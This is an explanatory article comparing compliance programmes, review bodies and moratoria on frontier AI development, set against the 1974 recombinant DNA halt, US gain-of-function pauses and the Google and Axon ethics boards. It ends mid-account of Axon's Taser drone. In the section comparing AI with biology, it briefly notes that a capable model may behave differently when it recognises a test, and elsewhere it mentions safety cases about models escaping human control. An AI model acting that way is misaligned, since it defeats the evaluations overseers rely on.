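# Compliance Programmes and Review Bodies Compared with Moratoria on AI Development

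## What compliance programmes, review bodies and moratoria are

Compliance programmes, review bodies and moratoria are ways to limit the potential harm from a technology still in development. A compliance programme consists of the rules, staff, training, records and checks an organisation uses to meet legal or security standards while its work continues. A review body is a committee that examines a project for ethical or safety problems and advises on it, sets conditions or refuses it. A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary stop to a defined kind of work. It may end after a fixed period, like the six-month pause for AI laboratories proposed in a 2023 open letter, or when a condition is met, or when whoever imposed it decides to lift it. Governments and companies have tried all three on artificial intelligence (AI). The current dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose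 models at or near the highest capability at the time.

Compliance measures and moratoria differ in their default. Under compliance rules, a developer carries on unless somebody finds a fault, while under a moratorium the developer stops until a set date or until a condition is met. The difference hardly matters when everyone agrees on how dangerous the work is, but it matters a great deal when nobody knows, because the work then continues under compliance rules and stays halted under a moratorium.

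Compliance measures take many forms, including audits, safety frameworks and regulatory sandboxes. In an audit, an outside party examines whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's guidance before the full rules apply.

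In US politics, "AI moratorium" often means a halt to AI legislation rather than to AI development. For example, American Action Forum's *Regulatory Approaches to AI* describes a bill that would have barred states from making or enforcing AI laws for ten years.

### Licences and vetoes

A licence is a permission that a developer must obtain before starting an activity or selling a product, and it sits between the two families. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full scheme for frontier models, which it calls approval regulation and bases mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A firm would need the regulator's authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the firm would plan an experiment to meet each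 one. Only a model that passed could go on sale. A firm is in the same position as under a moratorium until it receives its authorisation, after which it is running a compliance programme.

A country could also move gradually from one family towards the other. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that a mild duty to notify the government of a large training run could grow into a required risk assessment, and later into preapproval of the kind regulators already demand for some biological experiments and for rocket launches. No single step looks like a ban, but by the end a large training run is forbidden unless the regulator approves it.

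Review bodies can fall anywhere along this range. A manager can overrule a committee that only advises, and the work proceeds. If the committee's refusal is binding, its approval amounts to a licence for one project.

Some regimes combine a compliance rule with a pause. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes and opposes one in which a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. The term "pacing", popular in 2026, is vaguer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a jurisdiction, which a government could do with a licence, a cap on computation or a series of short pauses.

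### The stages at which a measure can act

A measure can act at any of four stages in the life of a frontier model. The first is pretraining, usually the largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The second is use by the developer's own staff, the third is release, and the fourth is use by customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recently supplied an example for each of the first three.

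For pretraining, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announcing that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). For the other two stages, internal use and general release, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic limited its internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. He also said that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests,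 improved.

Measures on customers' use differ because the model is already on sale and the duty depends on what somebody does with it. The usual example is risk-based rules, such as those in the EU AI Act, for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence.

These stages are easy to confuse. CyberScoop itself presented the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, whereas the passage StanislavKrym quotes is about pretraining. Delaying release has quite different effects from delaying pretraining.

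Development can continue when only release is stopped. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that built it, and they point out that it comes before everything the public sees. An unreleased model can still write code, design experiments and help to train its successor. By the time of their paper, Amodei had said that AI wrote roughly 90% of Anthropic's internal code. Staff also often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than those customers get. An unreleased model produces no user reports, press coverage or independent research, so regulators know less about it than about a product on sale.

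So far, legislation only partly covers AI systems that companies keep for internal use. Kwon and Casper found that a proposed US federal law had no enforcement mechanism for such systems. Laws in California and New York do address internal use, but they don't define key terms that determine when they apply, such as "extensively". *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, first among the challenges its own licensing scheme would face.

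A release stop still prevents customers from misusing a model, for example to break into a hospital's network. It does very little to keep AI research from speeding up beyond anyone's control.

A stop on pretraining also leaves gaps, since research continues on existing models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a projection by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group expects a longer delay from a waiting period, a fixed time after a new model is trained during which the developer may not use it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland's median estimate is that keeping it up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress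 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the group's model to a later milestone, superintelligence, and finds that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These figures come from one family of models of a process nobody has yet observed, so their ordering is more reliable than the number of days. They also measure something different from Amodei's "very substantial" six weeks, which he was comparing with the gap between American rivals, rarely more than a few months. Six weeks can be a large share of a company's lead but barely change when dangerous systems arrive.

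### Questions to ask of every case

Measures as unlike as a committee at a university and an export order need a common set of questions.

- Which harm does the measure address, and at what stage? A filter against questions about pathogens does nothing to stop a thief from copying the weights.
- Who can say no? It may be a regulator, a court, a committee, an auditor or a chief executive. It also matters whether that person or body answers to the people who want to go ahead.
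- What did developers change? A withdrawn product or a new test counts for more than a new document. The comparison should be with what the developer would have done anyway, which outsiders can rarely see. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining, and be about to spend the six weeks on later training that it had planned all along.
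- What did it cost, and how much delay did it cause? The cost includes benefits that arrive late or not at all, as well as fees and staff time.
- How did people evade it? They may move the work in-house, abroad or just below a threshold, or may interpret a vague term in their own favour.
- How did it end?

The last question is hard to answer for a moratorium. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once safety work has caught up. Red-lighting is simpler to design. Green-lighting between countries needs an institution that can evaluate frontier systems, which he expects to be difficult to set up unless the participants share algorithms and other secrets. If no one can approve the restart, a pause will tend to end when patience or political support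 runs out, regardless of the condition its founders set.

### A simple way to compare effects

For a compliance measure, a rough estimate needs three numbers:

reduction in expected harm = coverage × compliance × share of harm prevented among those who comply

Coverage is the fraction of expected harm that comes from activities the rule covers. Compliance is the fraction of that covered harm whose sources follow the rule. The third number is the fraction of harm from those sources that the rule prevents.

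In an invented example, a testing law covers 90% of the expected harm, developers who obey it account for 60% of that covered harm, and the tests prevent 30% of the harm those developers would otherwise cause. The law then prevents about 16% of the expected harm (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162). The reduction can't exceed the smallest factor, so even with perfect coverage and obedience, this law could prevent no more than 30%.

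Coverage has to be a share of harm, not of companies or products. Suppose a third of the harm covered in the example comes from internal use, and the legislature amends the law to apply only at release. Coverage drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and the total from 16% to about 11%, even though the law still applies to every product on the market. Coverage is also lower when harm comes from models too small for the law to cover. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objects that licensing only large-scale AI misses the large number of developers who build on free, less powerful models that are good enough for many purposes.

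The factors also depend on each other. The developers who comply most readily may be those who were already careful, in which case the rule prevents less among them than it would among the rest. The third factor can also be negative. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and he expects companies to continue dangerously with "a stamp of approval". If that approval reassures customers and officials who would otherwise have been wary, the measure does harm.

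A pause does not fit this product. It works through time, and it changes the position of people who ignore it. The sum is instead:

net reduction in expected harm = harm avoided while the pause lasts + lasting fall in risk from work done in the interval − risk added by those who do not stop

In another invented case, 100 units of harm are expected over a decade. A one-year pause avoids 4 units while it lasts. Safety research and better security during that year prevent another 10 in later years, while rivals who keep going add 6, for a net reduction of 8 units. If the pausing developers spend the year idle, the 10-unit reduction is lost and the pause adds 2 units of harm overall. The 4 units may also be an overestimate, because harm that a pause only postpones will return when work resumes. Most of a pause's lasting value therefore has to come from what people do during it.

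Even the first term can be negative, since a developer that stops building new models normally keeps using the one it has. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this in a scenario where computing power keeps growing during the pause. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 of exposure (danger accumulated over time) from the model already in use, but avoids 0.201 afterwards. If the pause starts later, the exposure avoided changes little, but the exposure added rises because the model in use is by then more dangerous. The two are equal for a pause beginning at month 12.8, and any later pause raises risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that the danger of advancing grows only in proportion to speed. Computing power left unused during a pause, often called an overhang, could allow a very fast catch-up, and if danger rises more steeply than speed, this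 would cancel some of the benefit.

On moratoria, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone while a follower six months behind continues. The leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This result largely follows from the model's calibration, which set the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. The model does show that an advocate of a unilateral pause has to estimate how far behind the others are, how fast they can close the gap, and how much less careful they would be in the lead.

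### Who favours which

Supporters of the lightest compliance rules want experimentation and investment to continue while agencies learn about the risks. Supporters of national standards want developers to have one set of rules instead of fifty, as American Action Forum recounts. Both groups believe that most AI work is worth having and that regulators can deal with specific harms as they appear.

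Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. But he does want to slow down, and would let the government block releases and internal training runs that present an unacceptable risk. Among compliance approaches, his is close to licensing.

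Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that very low risk requires many years of extra work, far longer than the American lead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to "stop the car" rather than slow down.

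Many people in the industry want the means to slow down but haven't decided to use them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberate pacing. According to the statement, no company or country will slow down alone because of competitive pressure. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, also wants society to build the means to slow down. His main worry about an international slowdown is that many versions would concentrate power or let authoritarian governments gain ground. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) is open to pacing but thinks a full pause would probably be a blunder, because work would resume later from a worse position.

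## Two research pauses in biology and the committees that followed

Biologists tried pauses and review committees decades before anyone proposed either for AI. In 1974 they voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that might make dangerous viruses worse. A review committee followed each pause, but the first oversaw a whole field and the second reviewed four projects.

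### The halt of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One step would have put the hybrid into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that step.

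Laboratory habits gave some grounds for worry. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes researchers handling viruses on open benches and moving cultures by sucking them into cotton-plugged pipettes. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, when it issued its first rules on recombinant DNA, so his history is partly an insider's account.

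By 1973 splicing had become much easier. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used a newly isolated enzyme to join two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the combined plasmid into E. coli. Boyer described the work at a conference that June, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to do this, and he met with six colleagues for one day in April 1974.

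In July the group published an open letter with four requests. The group asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. It asked them to "carefully weigh" any plan to link animal DNA to plasmids or to phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. It asked NIH to appoint a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting of the scientists involved early in 1975 to discuss how to deal with them.

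Other recombinant DNA work could continue. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as universally observed and as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. No inspectors checked compliance, so that judgement depends on how well the scientists knew one another's work.

### Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists from the United States and 12 other countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg made the final decisions on whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by warning the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

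The scientists nearly failed to agree. A panel on plasmids proposed a detailed scheme of restrictions, and Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked for a show of hands from panel members who had worked with organisms that cause epidemics. They had to admit they had very little such experience. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt without the panel's categories. On the third evening a group of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to write the rules themselves.

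The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning the participants agreed by an overwhelming show of hands that work should resume with safeguards, and at noon they adopted the whole statement, with four or five people against, including Watson and Cohen. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The pause had lasted seven months, and a compliance programme replaced it almost immediately in US laboratories.

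### Matching containment to hazard

In their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) adopted the central principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They admitted that their estimates were poor, so they proposed starting with strict standards and moving experiments to stricter or looser containment as they learned more.

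Containment came in two forms. Physical containment meant laboratory equipment and procedures, ranging from lab coats at the lowest level to airlocks and compulsory showers at the highest. Biological containment meant working with bacteria, plasmids and phages too weak to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Better evidence that an organism was unable to survive outside could justify lighter physical precautions.

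Berg and colleagues assigned the cloning of random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals to moderate-risk laboratories, with negative air pressure and weakened host organisms, because this DNA seemed more likely to hide viruses that could infect people. DNA from cold-blooded animals needed only a low-risk laboratory and the safest available hosts, unless the animal made something dangerous such as a toxin. Even low-risk laboratories had to stop pipetting by mouth. Work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature could stay in a minimal-risk laboratory.

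A few kinds of experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. The halt therefore remained in place only for experiments that nobody could adequately contain.

In July 1976, NIH turned the scheme into formal guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. The EK levels were named after K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli. EK1 used the ordinary K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so around ten would survive a one-millilitre spill. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm that the organisms were safe by feeding them to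 animals.

The guidelines depended on local enforcement. Institutions that received NIH money had to set up their own biosafety committees, which checked experiments against the national rules, while the national committee dealt with the rules themselves. These local committees still exist and must register with NIH. Institutions must report serious accidents and violations within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures to dangerous organisms.

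NIH did not substantially relax its guidelines until the end of 1978. By then a 1977 conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, had dismissed the fear that K-12 might become a dangerous gut pathogen, and several years of experience had supported that conclusion. According to the National Library of Medicine, the dangers proved minimal, as many scientists had expected. The guidelines nevertheless stayed in place for nearly 50 years before NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed, in August 2026, replacing them with a policy on all biohazards. Under that draft, according to a comparison by NIH (2026), each institution would give a written assurance of compliance, valid for four years, and post its committee's membership on its website.

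### Why the halt held, and what critics said

Berg had few people to persuade. The leading researchers fitted into one conference centre, published their results and attended the same meetings. NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw its money. The halt covered only two types of experiment, so most laboratories still had plenty to do. Everyone knew that a meeting within months would decide what came next.

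A sense of duty alone would probably not have kept researchers to the 1974 halt. From 1972, NIH scientists shared certain hybrid viruses only with outside researchers who signed an agreement on precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of those researchers broke it. The 1974 halt was much better publicized, had more prestige behind it and was due to end soon.

The main criticism was that scientists were judging themselves. The group Science for the People wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Molecular biologists helped write its letter to the conference, which the organisers handed out but the conference never formally discussed. The organisers kept the agenda to laboratory hazards and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, also regretted the absence of ecologists.

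Commercial activity also continued during the halt. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer splicing method in November 1974, four months after the halt began. The application broke no promise, because the letter concerned experiments, but it made the claim of disinterested self-restraint harder to believe. Companies without NIH grants later followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Public trust came more slowly than the scientists had hoped. For about five years after Asilomar, opponents fought the research in town meetings, courts and legislatures. Tension was especially high in Ann Arbor and Cambridge and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' caution with eventually calming public fears.

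Given what biologists learned later, the halt probably prevented very little harm. Fredrickson argues that the absence of disasters should not count when judging Asilomar, since nobody in 1975 could have known. That is fair to the people who made the decision, but anyone estimating what pauses achieve still has to count the result. The halt's lasting benefit was a containment system that everyone could work under. The halt could not settle how dangerous the work was because, as Fredrickson points out, the answers had to come from the experiments that worried people. Researchers got those answers after they resumed work under containment.

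### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research alters pathogens to make them more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, often to predict how they will evolve or to design vaccines. It became a public controversy in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers then voluntarily halted their work until January 2013.

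In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause such work voluntarily. Researchers could still test naturally occurring strains unless the tests were likely to enhance them, and agencies could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security.

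NIH's director, Francis Collins, said in December 2017 that the pause had initially halted 21 projects and that NIH had since granted exemptions allowing ten of them to continue. Some of the ten concerned MERS, for which researchers wanted animals they could infect to test treatments. The pause had been defined so broadly that it covered work the government did not really want to stop.

The government used the three years to study risks and benefits and to get advice on a permanent review process. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted that process, called P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight), and NIH lifted the pause. A funding agency that expected a project to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen had to refer it to a departmental panel before funding it. The panel examined the project's risks, benefits and safeguards,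 and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

### Four projects in the life of a panel

The panel reviewed four projects while the framework was active. The department's preparedness office, ASPR, records the outcomes in its *Research Reviews*.

Two of the projects were studies of how avian flu viruses spread among mammals. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, but the 2014 pause forced the researchers to move the money to other work. NIH's infectious disease institute referred the projects to the panel in 2018. The panel found no safer way to answer the question that would be equally effective, and it accepted both projects with changes to raise the benefits and reduce the dangers. The institute released the funds in 2019, so the pause lasted more than four years for these two groups.

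The panel rejected the high-risk parts of the other two projects, which the institute referred in 2019 and 2024. The institute paid for the rest of the 2019 project and for none of the 2024 one. The panel therefore approved no project unconditionally. It found half unacceptable as proposed and attached conditions to the other half, and the funder followed its advice every time.

The dispute was about projects that the review panel never saw. NIH had funded experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, through a non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance, that put parts of newly found bat coronaviruses into a known one. NIH decided beforehand that the work fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. Critics replied that one of the hybrids later made mice with human-type receptors sicker than the original virus did, and that the panel should have seen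 the proposal. The viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so the argument over whether NIH should have referred the work can be settled without knowing how the pandemic began.

Both sides could defend their reading because the rule depended on what a funder could "reasonably anticipate". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in January 2023 that the department had not given funders an adequate standard for interpreting those words. The officials who decided whether to refer a project also worked for the agency that wanted to fund it.

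In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies, and reported that more experiments would need special review. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the government would tell the public about risky projects.

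### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" abroad where oversight was inadequate, and for suspending such research in the United States at least until a new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) records that the White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, which put the deadline at 2 September.

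NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work two days after the order, and in June it told grant holders how it would terminate or suspend existing projects. Scientists complained early about the order's wording. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that May that several experts thought the order could stop valuable, low-risk studies.

NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 and at least several more later. The count comes from a report in Science, available in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so few experts see it as a likely source of a sudden epidemic. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. If the aim was to prevent pandemics, much of the suspension applied to research that was unlikely to cause one.

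The new policy arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or runs a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society (United States Government, 2026). The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening the protection of a vaccine and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy also bans funding for mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

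A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, remains eligible after review. It covers work that experts would give a "non-trivial likelihood" of leading to one of the seven outcomes. The new review body has to confirm that such a project does not belong in the banned category. That decision depends heavily on the difference between a non-trivial likelihood and a substantial risk, but the policy does not define "substantial risk".

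ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls the result "a single, clear standard", but Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She adds that researchers often cannot predict an experiment's result, which is why they run it. ASM (2026), the main professional society for microbiologists, supports strong oversight but warns that the bans would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that he would rather see money go into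 safer facilities and training.

The 2026 policy does improve on P3CO's referral process. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and their institution must certify the application. Funders must look for cases that both the researchers and the institution missed. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no such risk. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

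But the review process was still incomplete in late 2026. The government had given itself until October to create the review body. In early December, ASPR's page listed no members and no reviews under the new policy, and ASPR promised further details later. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place. The funding ban is therefore in force without a working procedure for releasing wrongly suspended projects.

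### Why the two committees differed

The recombinant DNA halt had a better restart plan than the later pauses. Berg's group asked for the halt, the committee and the meeting in one letter, and three working groups began drafting safety proposals that November. Participants left the conference with rules that laboratories could apply. The 2014 pause also led to a procedure, but only after more than three years. The 2025 suspension began before those who imposed it had settled what they wanted to ban, and it still had no end date 19 months later.

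The recombinant DNA committees had a steady supply of cases because the guidelines sorted experiments by type. A researcher who wanted to clone frog DNA could look up the required laboratory and host, and the local committee could check the answer. Under P3CO, a project reached the panel only if an official first concluded that it might create a pandemic pathogen. In terms of the rough estimate for compliance measures, the panel may have prevented a large share of the harm in the cases it reviewed, but its coverage was small if the critics are right about the projects it didn't review.

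The two systems had similar formal power. Both relied on the threat of losing federal money, and the P3CO panel and its 2026 successor can only recommend. They differed more in openness. The recombinant DNA committee met in public, so outsiders could follow why it tightened or relaxed a rule. The department did not name the members of the P3CO panel, and it does not publish proposals that the funder turned down. Outsiders can't tell from two unexplained refusals what standard the panel applied. The 2026 policy requires the review body to name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, so it should be easier to judge once it has recommendations to report.

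### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI most closely resembles recombinant DNA research in its early days, when a small group of experts understood the work, some of them were alarmed by it, and nobody could calculate the danger. AI developers have also borrowed the idea of graded containment. In their safety frameworks, they promise stricter safeguards as models become more capable, and Anthropic modelled its levels on those of biological laboratories. Fredrickson's observation about evidence also applies to AI, since developers will learn some facts about a dangerous model only by building and testing it.

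NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could enforce a rule by refusing a grant. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so a government that wants the same control needs a law, an export restriction or some other form of compulsion. Biology has a similar gap, because the 2026 ban does not reach privately funded work at institutions that take no federal life sciences money. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would need further legislation.

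A company also has more to lose by waiting. A biologist who stopped for seven months risked losing credit for a discovery, but rivals had stopped too, and public grants covered expenses. An AI developer that waits may lose customers and its lead. The firms that paused in 2026 decided individually, without the common halt that Berg's group obtained.

The scope of a moratorium on AI development is even harder to define. Berg's group could name two types of experiment to pause and let the rest of molecular biology continue. But pretraining improves a model's writing, programming and biology abilities together, and a developer cannot reliably leave out only the dangerous ones.

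AI has no good equivalent of the weakened E. coli either. Biologists could measure how many bacteria survived outside the laboratory and relax the rules when the number was low enough. Developers can test how often a model's safeguards fail, but a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a thief who copies its weights can run it anywhere. Academic biologists also published their methods and results, which let colleagues notice forbidden work. AI companies keep their most advanced training runs secret, so a promise to pause would need a kind of inspection that Asilomar did not require.

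## Ethics boards at Google, Axon and Stanford

Some AI companies began appointing ethics boards in the late 2010s. These boards had no public funder like NIH behind them, so they had only the power each company chose to give them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, treat such boards as an extra layer of defence on top of a company's other checks. No law required Google, the police supplier Axon or Stanford University to set one up, whereas China now requires many organisations to have an ethics committee. Google's board lasted nine days and Axon's about four years. Stanford's was still reviewing projects in late 2024, and it is the only one of the three that could delay the work.

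### Google's nine-day council

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company supplied the US Air Force with AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded with a set of AI principles, and on 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help apply them. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, named eight outside members who would consider hard cases such as face recognition. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The council had no veto and no set agenda, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), though Walker said its reports would "help keep us honest".

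Two of the eight drew objections the same day. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which made her an awkward choice so soon after Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics objected to her positions on gay and transgender rights. Four days later Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher on the list, announced that he had declined the invitation, as The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) recounts. Google employees then published a letter, which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, accusing the company of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. Nearly 2,500 of them signed a petition to remove James. On 4 April Google closed the council, and there is no record of it reviewing any projects.

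Better appointments might have saved the council without making it useful. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change product development, and Sam Gregory of the organisation Witness wanted a group with authority to refuse projects. Google's managers had already shown more restraint than the council could have imposed. Walker said when the council was launched that the company had chosen not to supply face recognition because it feared misuse.

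### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon, which sells Tasers and police body cameras, set up its board in 2018 to advise on AI in policing. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) sets out the terms. Axon picked the first members. Existing members suggested later ones, who joined with the board's approval. By mid-2019 there were eleven members, including technologists, lawyers and people from law enforcement. Each received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Members signed limited non-disclosure agreements that let them discuss a product freely once it was public, but not while Axon was developing it or if Axon dropped it. They could not approve or forbid anything, but they reported that Axon had never refused them information.

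Dozens of civil rights groups wrote to the board when it first met, arguing that no safeguard could make real-time face recognition on body cameras acceptable. In June 2019 the board concluded more narrowly that the technology was not yet reliable enough, with higher error rates for women, young people and people of colour, and asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Axon agreed the same day, according to *Responding to call from ethics board* (2019) by the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, was more guarded, saying that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

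It's hard to say how much this changed. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were then working on face matching for a product, and camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for an officer's whole shift. Giving up a future option was a concession, but a smaller one than withdrawing a product already on sale.

The commitment seems to have held for more than six years. In December 2025 police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes the test as a limited trial. The cameras check faces against a "high risk" watch list of about 7,000 people, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). Smith called the trial early-stage field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, who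 had once chaired the ethics board but no longer had a position at Axon, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that he was concerned Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

### The Taser drone

The board also spent more than a year on Project ION, a Taser mounted on a drone or robot, as The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) recounts. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun.

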